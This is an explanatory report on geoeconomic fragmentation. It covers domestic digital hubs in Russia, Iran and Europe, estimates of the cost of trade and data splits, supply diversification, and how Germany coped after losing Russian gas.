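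### When a domestic hub fails

A domestic hub can also be a weak point. Within four days in October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three of the six data centers of Yandex, which runs Russia's leading search engine along with taxi, payment, delivery and cloud services. Two of the centers shut down. The outages affected news sites, St. Petersburg's Pulkovo airport and services that monitor diabetics' blood sugar, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Some users couldn't access their money. People in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, for whom Yandex is a foreign hub, could no longer order taxis or food through it.

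Whitelists made the damage worse by keeping customers from reaching competing services. A Russian who travels for work told Pedler that during the Yandex outage he couldn't order groceries, call a taxi or use navigation, and that "alternative services simply aren't on the whitelists".

Yandex's cloud customers, who numbered about 64,000 by mid-2026, had better options. The company arranged with three Russian rivals to speed up the transfer of affected services (The Insider, *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones*, 2026). Having several suppliers helped even inside a partly closed network. But replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, and Yandex would have to buy some of it abroad to recover faster. Russia had moved its online services home but could not supply all the machines they need.

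Ukraine had dealt with the same danger differently. Shortly before the invasion in February 2022, its parliament changed the law so that government bodies could move data to foreign clouds, which a strict localization law would prohibit. Moving the data made it safer from missiles but made Ukraine more dependent on the American companies that held it.

### Iran's national network

Iran has built a National Information Network, which hosts banking, government services and domestic apps inside the country. Many of these can keep working when the government closes the international gateways.

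Iran had reason to fear relying on foreign hubs. Apple removed Iranian apps from its App Store in 2017, and GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, restricted Iranian accounts in 2019. Both cited American sanctions. Domestic hosting gives Iranian businesses an alternative to foreign companies that may have to refuse them service.

But the longest interruption came from Iran's own government, which cut off the global internet for 88 days during the war in 2026. By mid-June it had begun to restore access gradually, according to *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026). Later that month, users said that connections had become slower and that Instagram and TikTok were very hard to reach even with a VPN (Habibinia, 2026, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*). *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026), published on a site that openly opposes the government,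 says that access has since become more expensive and that a lucrative black market has formed in VPNs that bypass the blocks.

Iran had the year's largest decline in Freedom House's 2026 report. Its score fell from 13 to 9, level with China and Myanmar, according to Radio Farda's *فریدام هاوس*. Lawmakers have also received a draft bill to tighten censorship further. Critics say it resembles an earlier bill that its backers abandoned because of the controversy it caused, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*.

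The national network also makes it easier for the government to use its power. A government that needs the global internet to run its banks and ministries does itself serious harm by closing the gateways, much as the EU would have harmed itself by cutting off the Russian banks that handled its energy payments. Once its banks and ministries run on the national network, the government can cut citizens off from the rest of the world with much less harm to itself.

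Iran still relies on imported equipment, and its remaining foreign traffic runs through cables that other countries or companies partly control. Its national network protects domestic services from a foreign cut-off, but it can't replace connections to foreign customers, research or relatives abroad.

### Europe's attempt to replace software without closing the network

European governments worry about American companies for a similar reason. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. That October, the court confirmed it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

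The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has also moved its administration's email from Microsoft to open-source programs and is replacing Microsoft Office with LibreOffice. In January 2026 the French government said its departments would switch from Teams and Zoom to Visio, a French video service, by 2027.

None of this stops a European from using Microsoft or Google. The governments are improving their own outside options without taking away anyone else's, so this is diversification rather than fragmentation. Choosing open-source software also matters, because if one company that runs it raises its prices or refuses service, another can take over the same programs and files. A government that moved all its offices to a single closed domestic product would still depend on a hub.

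Splitting the internet has so far done little to reduce the leverage of foreign hubs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still hold most of the European cloud market, and the chips in European data centers mostly come from American designers and Asian factories. Storing data in Europe isn't enough if an American company runs the data center, because that company is still subject to American law. In June 2025, Microsoft France's legal director told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the company would never have to pass French data to American authorities.

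### The case for digital sovereignty

Advocates of digital sovereignty can point to threats that came true, such as the US National Security Agency's tapping of the links between Google's data centers. Drake and colleagues describe how Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance led many governments to discuss or pursue keeping data within their borders.

Preparing for a cutoff has also worked at least once. After the 2014 sanctions, Russia moved domestic card payments to its own processing system. When Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022, cards from Russian banks therefore kept working inside the country, though the two companies could still stop them from working abroad.

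Sovereignty also has a democratic justification. Voters can change their own country's privacy or competition laws, but they have no say over a foreign government that gives orders to the company holding their data. If everyone buys the best foreign service today, a domestic one may never grow large enough to compete, and waiting until an emergency to build one would be too late.

These arguments are strongest for services a country could not do without for even a few days, such as payments, government records and emergency communications. They give much less support to blocking foreign messengers or news sites. A domestic messenger can serve as a backup without a ban on WhatsApp, just as the spare hub in the ten-user network worked as a backup without cutting any links. A ban helps a new platform gain users, as it did for MAX, but it removes the alternative that would protect those users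 from their own government.

How much a citizen gains from a domestic hub therefore depends partly on the country's courts and elections. A European who distrusts a government service can sue, vote against the government or switch to a foreign product, while a Russian in a whitelist zone has almost none of these options.

### What data rules and shutdowns cost

The most detailed estimates of the cost of restricting data come from OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025). The report combines a 2022 business survey, which received 85 full responses from 32 economies, with estimates from trade data of how restrictions on digital services affect the cost of exporting. It then enters both sets of results into the WTO's model of the world economy, which uses 2017 data.

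The model includes a benefit of regulation as well as its costs, because customers may buy more from foreign companies they trust with their data. The table shows the projected effects of several policies.

| Policy | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Every country strictly limits data transfers to all others | −8.45% | −4.53% |
| Rival blocs strictly limit transfers to each other | −1.76% | −0.94% |
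| No country regulates data transfers | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| Countries with no rules or very strict ones adopt safeguards that still allow transfers | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| Every country requires local storage but allows transfers | +0.19% | +0.04% |
| Every country requires local storage and bans transfers in finance, telecoms and information technology | −0.95% | −0.56% |

A split into blocs costs about a fifth as much as a complete split, partly because many countries already restrict data. Requiring only local storage would raise world GDP slightly, because countries with stricter rules would have to relax them. (The executive summary instead gives a small loss for local storage, and puts the cost of rival blocs at more than 1%.) Extending storage rules and transfer bans to every sector would lower world GDP by 4.63%. So a government can cheaply keep a copy of important data within reach,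 provided that it doesn't also stop the data from leaving.

However, the inputs are rough. In a small survey, firms expected local storage to raise their data-management costs by 16% on average, and by around 55% if the rules also banned transfers, but about 30% said they did not know. The estimate of how much trust adds to sales rests on the same survey. The OECD and WTO advise readers to focus more on how the effects arise than on the exact numbers.

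The model also leaves out economies of scale and network effects, which could lower the cost of restrictions by improving domestic platforms or raise it by weakening global ones. It assigns no value to being harder to coerce, so its results show roughly what that protection would cost a country, but not whether it would be worth the cost.

Shutdowns cost much more per day. Researchers usually estimate the cost by multiplying a country's daily output by the share that depends on the internet, the length of the shutdown and the share of people affected. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution used a method of this kind in 2016 to estimate that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries had cost at least $2.4 billion in one year. The same year, Deloitte estimated the daily loss per 10 million people at $23.6 million in a highly connected country and $6.6 million in a moderately connected one.

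At those rates, 88 days without the internet would cost a country of 90 million people, about the size of Iran, between $5 billion and $19 billion. This estimate is rough because Deloitte's figures are for short, complete shutdowns. Over three months, some businesses would adapt and others would close for good. Iran's domestic services could also keep running, which probably lowered the cost and made it easier for the government to keep the gateways closed.

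## What would splitting the world economy cost?

In economic models, splitting the world into two trading blocs lowers world output by roughly 2% to 7% in the long run, and lowers income in some poorer regions by more than 10%. Splitting only a few high-tech sectors would cost far less. These figures all come from simulations, because today's economy has never been split this way. So far economists have measured only a modest shift of trade and investment away from geopolitical rivals.

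The often-cited range of losses, 0.2% to 7%, comes from *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism*, an IMF staff note by Aiyar, Chen and colleagues (2023). They define "geoeconomic fragmentation" as a policy-driven reversal of global economic integration, which excludes changes due to new tastes or technology. They estimate that losses could reach 8% to 12% in some countries if technology also stopped spreading between blocs.

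Each of these ranges comes from a single model, not a survey of many studies. The first is from *Fragmentation in Global Trade* (Bolhuis, Chen and Kett, 2023), which simulated a mild split with easily replaced imports for the low end and a severe split with hard-to-replace imports for the high end. Its central estimate for the severe split is 2.3%. The second is from *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2022) and covers the poorer of its two blocs.

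### How a shift in trade becomes a loss of income

The reasoning behind such estimates is easiest to follow in a formula from Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*. They proved that many different trade models give the same answer once two numbers are known. One is λ, the share of a country's spending that goes to home goods. The other is the trade elasticity ε, the percentage by which imports fall relative to home purchases when trade costs rise by 1%. (Economists usually write it as a negative number, but here it is positive.) The formula is

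real income after ÷ real income before = (λ after ÷ λ before)^(−1/ε)

In the simplest version, each country makes one distinct good. A trade barrier makes foreign goods more expensive, so buyers switch to home goods. How much they switch depends on how much import prices rise and how readily buyers respond to prices. If we know how much they switched and how readily they respond, we can work out the price rise, and from that how much purchasing power the country lost.

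Suppose the home share rises from 75% to 85%. With a trade elasticity of 5, real income falls by about 2.5%. With an elasticity of 2, it falls by about 6%, because buyers who rarely switch must have faced a much larger price rise to change their spending that much. If trade stopped altogether, the loss would be 5.6% with the higher elasticity and 13.4% with the lower. A country that imports little would lose less. In 2000 imports made up 7% of American spending, and Arkolakis and colleagues calculated that ending all trade would have cost the United States between 0.7% and 1.4% of its income.

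The trade elasticity is one less than the elasticity of substitution σ, so Clayton and colleagues' value of 6 for goods and services outside finance corresponds to a trade elasticity of 5, and their value of 1.78 for finance corresponds to 0.78. Their formula for the price effect of a cut-off has the same form as this one. Prices rise by the same amount whether a foreign supplier withdraws or the customer's own government bans it. Unless home suppliers improve, as in the doom loop, a country that leaves a hub to escape its leverage therefore imposes on itself roughly the same harm that the hub's controller could have threatened. It bears that cost every year, even if no threat would ever have come.

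Forecasting the cost of a partial split requires a prediction of how much trade will survive, because the formula depends on the new home share. That prediction isn't needed for past changes, where statistics show the share, or for a complete end to trade, where the share must be 100%. The formula also assumes that trade is balanced and that the elasticity stays the same as imports dwindle.

Firms import parts and materials too, so a barrier raises costs at several stages of production. Bolhuis and colleagues use an approximation in which the loss roughly doubles if inputs from other firms make up half of firms' costs. The 2.5% loss in the example would then become about 5%.

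Some products are also harder to replace than an average elasticity implies. Bolhuis and colleagues approximate the price rise in each sector with the same cut-off formula, using the share of supply that came from the other bloc. The table shows the results for a country that loses half its supply.

| Sector | Trade elasticity | Price rise after losing half the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all sectors | 6.0 | 12% |
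| Mining products | 3.4 | 23% |
| Farm products | 2.9 | 27% |
| Mining products, after one year | 1.2 | 76% |
| Farm products, after one year | 1.0 | 94% |

The figures in the last two rows are so high because buyers need time to find new suppliers. Research that Bolhuis and colleagues draw on found that buyers' response after one year is only 36% of their full response, which takes 7 to 10 years.

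### Four models of a split

Aiyar and colleagues compare four studies: the two already mentioned, the IMF's October 2022 outlook for Asia and the Pacific, and *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021). *Sizing Up* models a split in electronics, machinery and transport equipment only.

| Study | Who separates | What they stop trading | Long-run loss |
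|---|---|---|---|
| IMF (2022) | Blocs based on the March 2022 UN vote on Russia's invasion of Ukraine | High-tech goods and energy | 1.2% of world output, or 1.5% with new barriers in other sectors |
| Bolhuis and colleagues, mild | The US and EU from Russia and China, with everyone else free to trade | Everything with Russia, high-tech goods with China | 0.3% of world output (range 0.2–0.9%) |
| Bolhuis and colleagues, severe | The US and EU from Russia and China, with every other country joining one side | Everything | 2.3% of world output (range 1.9–7.0%) |
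| Cerdeiro and colleagues | China from the US, China from the OECD countries, or China, the US and Germany from one another | High-tech goods | 0–8.5%, depending on the country |
| Góes and Bekkers, limited | Eastern and Western blocs based on UN voting | Electronics | 0.4–1.9%, depending on the region |
| Góes and Bekkers, broad | The same blocs | Trade in all sectors | 1–8% in Western regions, 8–12% in Eastern ones |

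We can't rank these studies by the size of the losses they estimate. The first three rows show averages for the whole world, and the rest show losses for single countries or regions. One region could lose 12% while the world as a whole loses much less. VoxEU's *Geo-economic fragmentation and the world economy*, a summary of the IMF note, calls a like-for-like comparison impossible.

The studies also measure losses over different periods. Bolhuis and colleagues compare the economy before the split with the economy after it has fully adjusted. Góes and Bekkers simulate each year to 2040 and report the total income lost as a share of what the region would have had over those years.

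The studies use different elasticities even for the same kinds of goods. For electronics, Cerdeiro and colleagues use 2.6 and Góes and Bekkers use 7.8. If a country lost half its supply of electronics, prices would rise by about 31% with the first value and 9% with the second. For farm goods and natural resources, Góes and Bekkers use about 10, while Bolhuis and colleagues use values near 3. Góes and Bekkers may therefore understate the cost of losing raw materials, even though their totals are the highest.

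No single model produced both the 7% and the 8–12%, so the difference between them should not be read as the extra loss from technology. The 7% comes from a model in which imports are much harder to replace than in most trade research, with an average elasticity of about 2.1, whereas Góes and Bekkers get their large losses with fairly high elasticities.

Comparing scenarios within one study is more informative. In Bolhuis and colleagues' model, the long-run loss is 0.3% of world output under the mild split and 2.3% under the severe one. The severe split costs 4.8% in the first year. Lowering only the average elasticity from 6 to 2.1 roughly triples the long-run loss, about as much as the simple formula predicts.

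The estimated loss also depends on how countries are assigned to blocs. In their main scenario, Bolhuis and colleagues place most countries with either the United States or China, depending on which they trade with more. This keeps the loss down, and when they assigned countries by UN voting instead, it rose to 3.2%. The ranking by votes initially placed Russia in the American bloc, so they had to reassign it manually.

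Counting raw materials separately also raises the estimated losses. Many models treat mining as one sector, as if a factory could use gold in place of natural gas. Bolhuis and colleagues tracked 136 commodities in 145 countries and calculated what would happen if all international trade stopped. Adding this detail to their model more than doubled the estimated losses in low-income countries and raised them by 25% in emerging economies and 4% in rich ones.

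### When knowledge stops crossing borders

The simple formula treats a country's technology as fixed. In Góes and Bekkers' model, firms also learn from what they import. A factory that buys better components sees better designs, which it can copy or improve on. For one sector with a home and a foreign source of inputs, the flow of new ideas is proportional to

h^(1 − β) × A^β + (1 − h)^(1 − β) × B^β

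where h is the share of inputs bought at home, A is home productivity, B is foreign productivity and β is the strength of learning, which they set at 0.44. Suppose again that the home share rises from 75% to 85%. If foreign suppliers are as productive as home ones, the flow of ideas falls by 4%. If they are four times as productive, it falls by 9%. A poor country therefore loses more by cutting itself off from rich ones, and the loss grows over time as its firms miss one improvement after another.

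This learning accounts for most of the damage in some places. India loses 1% to 2% of its income in the version without learning and 7% to 10% with it. Russia loses about the same in both, because it starts out richer and buys fewer inputs from the West. Western countries keep innovating almost as before, so nearly all their losses come directly from lost trade.

The result depends on how Góes and Bekkers chose β. They simulated growth from 2004 to 2019 with different values and kept the one that best matched actual growth across regions. The model allows for investment and a growing workforce, but in it, any other catching up by poor countries comes from imports. Some of that catching up may actually have come from better schools, returning migrants or published research, which would continue after a trade split. Góes and Bekkers note that in other models technology spreads regardless of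 how much countries trade. Cerdeiro and colleagues avoid part of the problem by estimating the spread of knowledge from data on patents and research spending.

India's loss also depends on its placement in the Eastern bloc, which is based on its UN votes. India has a long-running border dispute with China and might well stay neutral or lean toward the United States. Góes and Bekkers tested Latin America in both blocs and found that its losses were 100% to 150% larger in the Eastern one.

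### Estimates since the tariff increases of 2025

More recent estimates of a full split are near the top of the IMF note's range for trade. In April 2025, as the United States and China raised tariffs on each other, WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala warned that a division into two blocs could lower world output by nearly 7% in the long run. In January 2025, the World Economic Forum estimated a worst-case loss of $5.7 trillion, or about 5% of world output.

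In June 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) raised that figure to $6.9 trillion, or 6.4%. Countries outside the two blocs would lose 10.7% of their output. NERA, the consultancy that did the calculations, used the same model both times but updated its assumptions about tariffs, retaliation and restrictions on services. The higher total mostly reflects these new assumptions, so it is weak evidence that economists had previously underestimated the harm.

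The model also includes the productivity lost when governments restrict investment or exclude countries from payment systems. These losses may help explain why its worst case is more than twice Bolhuis and colleagues' central estimate. Including them makes the model more useful for studying hubs such as SWIFT, but the modelers have to choose how large the losses are, with little experience to guide them.

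The World Economic Forum also estimates that policies already in force cost the world $213–307 billion a year and add 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points to inflation. That cost is 0.2% to 0.3% of world output, judging by the output implied by the Forum's worst case, and is close to the loss from Bolhuis and colleagues' mild split. The estimate comes from a simulation of current policies, not a measurement of lost output, although the Forum describes it as a cost the world is already paying.

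### How far trade has actually split

When Aiyar and colleagues wrote in January 2023, governments were imposing more and more trade restrictions, but trade data showed few clear signs of a split outside the countries under sanctions. A year later the signs were clearer. *Changing Global Linkages* (Gopinath, Gourinchas, Presbitero and Topalova, 2024) found that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, trade between a US-leaning and a China-leaning bloc fell by about 12%, and new foreign direct investment by about 20%, relative to flows within the blocs.

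These figures measure changes in trade, not lost income. Some of the trade also shifted to indirect routes. As China's share of American imports fell, Mexico and Vietnam sold more to the United States and bought more from China. This rerouting limits the damage to output but leaves much of the old dependence on China in place, since the Vietnamese goods may contain Chinese parts.

*Are We Fragmented Yet?* (Fernández-Villaverde, Mineyama and Song, 2024) estimates the effect on output by combining many indicators into one index of fragmentation and tracking how economies developed after the index changed unexpectedly. They found that fragmentation harms the world economy and that emerging economies suffer more than rich ones. Within the OECD countries, it hurt manufacturing, construction, finance, and wholesale and retail trade. The damage appeared immediately, whereas the benefits of reintegration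 arrived slowly. If the same holds for a larger split, a country that cuts ties during a crisis will recover slowly after restoring them.

It is hard to tell how much of this harm fragmentation caused, because wars and pandemics push countries apart and also reduce output in other ways. Separating the two requires assumptions about which came first. Political alignment is also hard to measure. *Measuring Geopolitical Fragmentation*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, warns that conclusions may depend on how researchers calculate it from UN votes.

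Studies of single events give firmer evidence, though on a smaller scale. Aiyar and colleagues cite research finding that American importers and consumers bore the full cost of the American tariffs on China in 2018 and 2019, and that employment fell. Another study they cite estimated that the productivity of British firms fell by 2% to 5% in the three years after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union. Britain was still a member during those years, so productivity fell before any new trade barriers existed, while firms were uncertain about future trade rules. Most models of a split leave out this uncertainty.

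These measurements cannot confirm or refute a loss of 7%, because they cover small changes, in which buyers could usually find another supplier. In a complete split, many of those suppliers would be out of reach too.

### Who would bear the cost

Low-income countries would lose the most in Bolhuis and colleagues' severe split, at 10.8% of output in the first year and 4.3% in the long run. Rich countries would lose 2.1% in the long run and emerging economies 2.5%. Many low-income countries are small, depend on exporting a few commodities and import others that they can't produce. In the mild split, low-income countries would gain slightly, because both sides would still trade with them and shift some business to them.

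The cost therefore depends heavily on whether other countries must choose a side. The severe split doesn't isolate this effect because it also covers more goods, but Cerdeiro and colleagues' scenarios do. The table shows the effects if China and the United States stop trading high-tech goods and other countries either keep trading with both or have to align with their larger trading partner. It includes only the losses and gains from moving production to less or more suitable places, not the effects of the spread of knowledge.

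| Country | Output change if others trade with both | Output change if others must align |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.6% | −1.4% |
| United States | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| Germany | 0.0% | −3.3% |
| South Korea | +0.1% | −2.0% |
| Malaysia | +0.4% | −1.5% |
| Japan | +0.1% | −1.0% |
| Mexico | +0.4% | +0.8% |
| Czech Republic | 0.0% | +1.8% |

The two countries that start the split lose less than several that had no part in the decision. Germany and South Korea lose because their industries do business on both sides. Mexico gains because it already trades mostly with the United States, where it no longer has to compete with China. The table also shows how a defense against hub capture can become a way of imposing costs on other countries. If the United States wanted only to reduce its own dependence on Chinese electronics, it wouldn't need to make South Korea choose a side, and South Korea would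 lose almost nothing.

*Geoeconomic Fragmentation and Commodity Markets* (Alvarez, Benatiya Andaloussi and colleagues, 2023) found that splitting commodity markets between two blocs could cause large price changes, particularly for minerals used in clean energy and for some farm products. The worldwide loss looks modest because gains and losses for producers and consumers partly cancel out, but individual countries could still have to pay far more for imported food.

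NERA estimates that current policies reduce growth by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points in the West and by about 0.1 points in both the East and the neutral countries. But if the split deepened, neutral countries would suffer the most, because trade makes up a larger share of their output.

Within rich countries, Aiyar and colleagues expect higher prices to hurt poorer households the most, since cheap imports benefited them disproportionately. The World Economic Forum, however, estimates that current policies reduce real wages in the United States by 0.33% for low-skilled workers and 0.66% for highly skilled ones. Both findings can be true, because prices and wages affect households separately, and a smaller percentage loss can still be harder to bear for a family with no savings.

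## Does a more closed economy withstand shocks better?

A country might accept a permanent loss of a few percent of its output to protect itself from something worse. But in most models, closing an economy makes it less stable as well as poorer, because it then depends more on its own factories, ports and weather. These models mostly simulate accidents, not deliberate damage by whoever captures a hub. The best recent test of a deliberate cut-off is Russia's halt of most gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, which hurt Germany much less than many had forecast.

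### Why several sources are safer than one

Suppose a country gets a product from several places, each of which has good and bad years. If all the sources are equally unreliable, the variance of the total supply is

v × [H + r(1 − H)]

where v is the variance of a single source, r is the correlation between any two sources, and H is Hirschman's index, the sum of the squared supply shares. The table shows the typical swing in supply (its standard deviation), with a fully closed economy set at 100.

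| Where the supply comes from | H | Unrelated shocks (r = 0) | Weakly related (r = 0.25) | Nearly identical (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from home | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 80% from home, 5% from each of four foreign countries | 0.65 | 81 | 86 | 98 |
| 40% from home, 15% from each of the four | 0.25 | 50 | 66 | 96 |

Closing the border removes foreign shocks but moves the country to the top row, where every domestic shock hits the whole supply. Spreading purchases helps a lot if bad years come at different times in different places, but hardly at all if they come everywhere at once.

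The formula applies only if the sources supply the same thing. If a car needs ten different parts, each from a single supplier that fails in one year out of 20, production stops in 40% of years. Critics of long supply chains are right about that danger, but moving all ten suppliers home would lower that figure only if they became more reliable there. Adding a second, independent supplier for each part would lower it to 2.5%.

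### What the models find

Lan, Malacrino and colleagues (2022) tested diversification in a chapter of the IMF's April 2022 *World Economic Outlook*, using a model of 64 countries and 33 sectors. They simulated a 25% cut in the labor supply of a country resembling China. With today's suppliers, GDP fell by 0.8% in the average country. They then diversified supply by averaging each country's actual purchases with an equal split among all countries, which roughly halved the share bought at home. Diversifying reduced the average GDP loss by almost half.

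The world's loss, weighted by the size of each economy, fell only from 3.2% to 2.6%, because most of the damage was in the country where the shock began. The other countries' contribution to that loss fell from 0.5 to 0.2 percentage points.

Making suppliers easier to replace helped even more. Raising the elasticity of substitution between inputs from different countries from 0.5 to 2 in the model cut losses outside the source country by about four-fifths. Companies can make suppliers easier to replace by standardizing parts. General Motors, for example, announced it was working with chipmakers to reduce the number of different chips it uses by 95%.

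The chapter also simulated many shocks at once, drawn from past changes in productivity, with an average correlation of 25% between countries. Diversification then reduced the volatility of GDP by only 5%, much less than the table above suggests. This is probably because a country's own workers and machines still produce its GDP wherever their inputs come from. In a scenario based on the first four months of the COVID-19 pandemic, diversification didn't help.

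*Global Supply Chains in the Pandemic*, by Bonadio, Huo, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, used the strictness of each country's lockdown and the share of its work that people could do from home to estimate how much labor it lost. In the 2020 version, GDP fell by an average of 29.6%, with about a quarter of the fall coming through global supply chains. Without any trade, the average fall would have been 30.2%, because firms would have relied more on domestic suppliers that were also in lockdown. A country would have gained from closing its economy only if its own lockdown was milder than its trading partners'.

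The OECD's *Global value chains*, a brief written during the pandemic, models an attempt to bring production home in which every country imposes a 25% tariff on all imports and gives domestic producers subsidies worth 1% of GDP. In the model, world trade falls by about 18% and world GDP by 5.5%, with losses ranging from 1.1% in India to 13.1% in Canada.

The modelers then raised the cost of trading with one country at a time by 10%. On average, GDP moved 0.63% from its usual level in the open economy and 1.03% in the localized one, while consumption moved 1.77% and 2.70%, respectively. Localization made GDP less stable in 16 of the 22 countries and regions. South Korea gained the most stability, about three-quarters of a percentage point, but its GDP was 7.4% lower.

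Part of this result follows from how the simulation defines a localized economy. The OECD's *Understanding trade dependency and the impacts of disruptions*, a chapter of its 2025 *Supply Chain Resilience Review*, reports that the same simulation also halved the elasticities that govern how easily buyers switch between home and foreign products and among foreign ones. One reason is that governments may give subsidies only to firms that buy at home. But firms that can't switch suppliers will suffer more from almost any shock. The simulation is therefore good evidence against tariffs combined with rigid purchasing rules, and weaker evidence against subsidizing a few home factories while leaving firms free to buy elsewhere.

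None of these models includes the cost of finding and keeping extra suppliers, so they don't show the net benefit of diversification. Data from the pandemic are mixed. An OECD study, *Policies to strengthen the resilience of global value chains*, found that disruptions abroad reduced domestic output more when supply was concentrated in a few countries. But Lan and colleagues also cite research on French firms that found negligible gains from diversification.

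### When the supplier chooses the moment

A defender of closed borders can reply that the OECD simulation tests the wrong kind of shock, because it models accidents rather than deliberate attacks. Its trade costs are as likely to fall as to rise, and shocks to different countries are independent. Someone who had captured a hub would target the product that is hardest to replace and wait until customers needed it most.

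A hostile supplier can cut off a country during every emergency, while accidental failures rarely coincide with one. Suppose a country has an emergency in one month out of 50, and a supplier fails by accident equally often. If the two are unrelated, they coincide about once in 200 years.

A captor can also make separate suppliers fail together. Four equal suppliers give a concentration index of 0.25, but if three of them belong to a coalition that imposes sanctions jointly, they act as one supplier with 75% of the market, and the index is effectively 0.625. The IMF's form of diversification mostly means buying less at home, so it could increase a foreign coalition's leverage if the new suppliers belonged to it.

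This objection supports choosing suppliers for their political independence and, to some extent, keeping production at home. But a closed economy can face deliberate attacks too, as Ukraine's drone strikes on Yandex's data centers showed.

### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 Germany bought 55% of its gas from Russia, mostly through pipelines, and had no terminal of its own for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship. That summer, the Russian gas company Gazprom began withholding almost a fifth of its usual pipeline deliveries to Europe. It also kept Germany's largest gas storage site, which it controlled, almost empty. The price of gas rose from less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the start of the year to a peak of nearly €150 in December.

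After invading Ukraine, Russia cut off gas to Poland and Bulgaria because they refused to pay in rubles, while offering to open a new pipeline to Germany. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) describes this as a strategy to divide Europe. In June 2022, Russia reduced deliveries through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, and it stopped them on August 31.

Studies financed by German unions and business associations had predicted that a cut-off of Russian gas would lower output by 6% to 12%. Moll, Schularick and several coauthors had predicted 1% to 3%. German GDP grew by almost 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. These figures don't show how much Germany would have grown with Russian gas, and Moll and colleagues are judging a forecast that two of them helped make. But they point out that a 12% loss would imply that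 the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12%.

Germany replaced much of the missing gas with gas from other countries, including American LNG that arrived through Dutch terminals. It opened its first LNG terminal in December 2022, less than four months after the pipeline stopped. From July 2022 to March 2023, the country used about 20% less gas than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%.

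Economists had argued over whether a shortage of gas would spread from one industry to the next until most factories stopped. The answer depends heavily on whether firms can replace even a little of their gas. In a simple model of production,

output after ÷ output before = [1 − a + a × g^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where a is the share of gas in total costs, g is the fraction of gas still available, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between gas and everything else. Suppose that gas makes up 1% of costs and a fifth of it disappears. If nothing can replace gas, so that σ is zero, output falls by the full 20%. With σ at only 0.05, it falls by 2.7%, the figure that Moll and colleagues also give, and with σ at 0.1 by 0.7%.

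What happened fits the milder cases. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20%, but total industrial production fell only slightly. A factory that could no longer get a chemical from a German plant could often import it.

GDP leaves out part of the cost. German real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950, although gas was not the only cause of inflation. EU governments set aside about €650 billion from September 2021 to early 2023 to shield households and firms from energy prices, according to the Brussels research group Bruegel. Most of this money moved the burden to taxpayers, so adding it to the lost output would count some of the damage twice.

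The outcome also depended on policy. Tarek Hassan points out in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023) that such forecasts assume governments let prices reflect the shortage. Germany did this fairly well. Its gas subsidy covered 80% of a household's earlier use, so anyone who used less gas still saved its full market price. Freezing the price would have removed much of the reason to use less.

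Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have coped without the five extra months of gas deliveries from April to August. Its gas stores were about 65% full at the end of the winter, and without those deliveries they would still have been about 25% full.

If so, Germany's fear of a cut-off gave Russia more leverage than the gas itself did. The German government kept buying Russian gas and, in many observers' view, gave Ukraine less support because it expected an economic catastrophe. A hub's leverage depends on what its users believe they would lose, so a government can reduce that leverage by finding out in advance how well its economy would adapt.

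The case supports diversification more than closing borders. Germany had bought too much from one supplier, but it recovered quickly because it could buy from others. It also gained a new dependence, since the United States supplied about 45% of the EU's LNG in 2024. But LNG buyers can switch suppliers more easily than pipeline customers, because a tanker from another country can use the same terminal.

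### Do firms buy enough protection on their own?

Companies already have a strong reason to protect themselves from supply disruptions. A McKinsey study estimated that disruptions cost the average firm 42% of a year's pretax earnings per decade, so avoiding all of them would save it about 4% a year. *Supply Chain Resilience* (Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier, 2023) examines whether firms still diversify too little.

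In their model, each firm needs one critical input. It can buy from a cheaper foreign supplier, a safer domestic one, or both, and it pays a fixed cost to set up each relationship. A supplier may fail alone, or a shock may stop every supplier in its country.

Firms diversify too little when their customers would get much of the benefit. Suppose a second supplier costs 8 and raises a firm's chance of operating by ten percentage points. If the firm earns 60 whenever it operates, the second supplier adds only 6 to its average earnings, so the firm declines. But if customers also gain 40 beyond what they pay whenever the firm operates, the average benefit to society is 10, which exceeds the cost.

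Firms diversify too much when they mainly hope to take business from rivals. Suppose a firm earns 100 when it operates, but 50 of this comes at its rivals' expense, and its customers gain 20. Society then gains 70 when the firm operates. If a second supplier makes the firm 10 percentage points more likely to operate, the firm gains 10 on average and pays for the supplier, though society gains only 7.

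How demand responds to prices determines which effect is larger. In the standard case, where buyers are equally sensitive at every price, the two effects cancel. Firms still diversify too little because they charge more than their products cost to make. If the government can't correct those prices directly, it should subsidize diversification. If buyers become more sensitive as prices rise, firms may overinvest in resilience, and the government may do better to discourage that investment.

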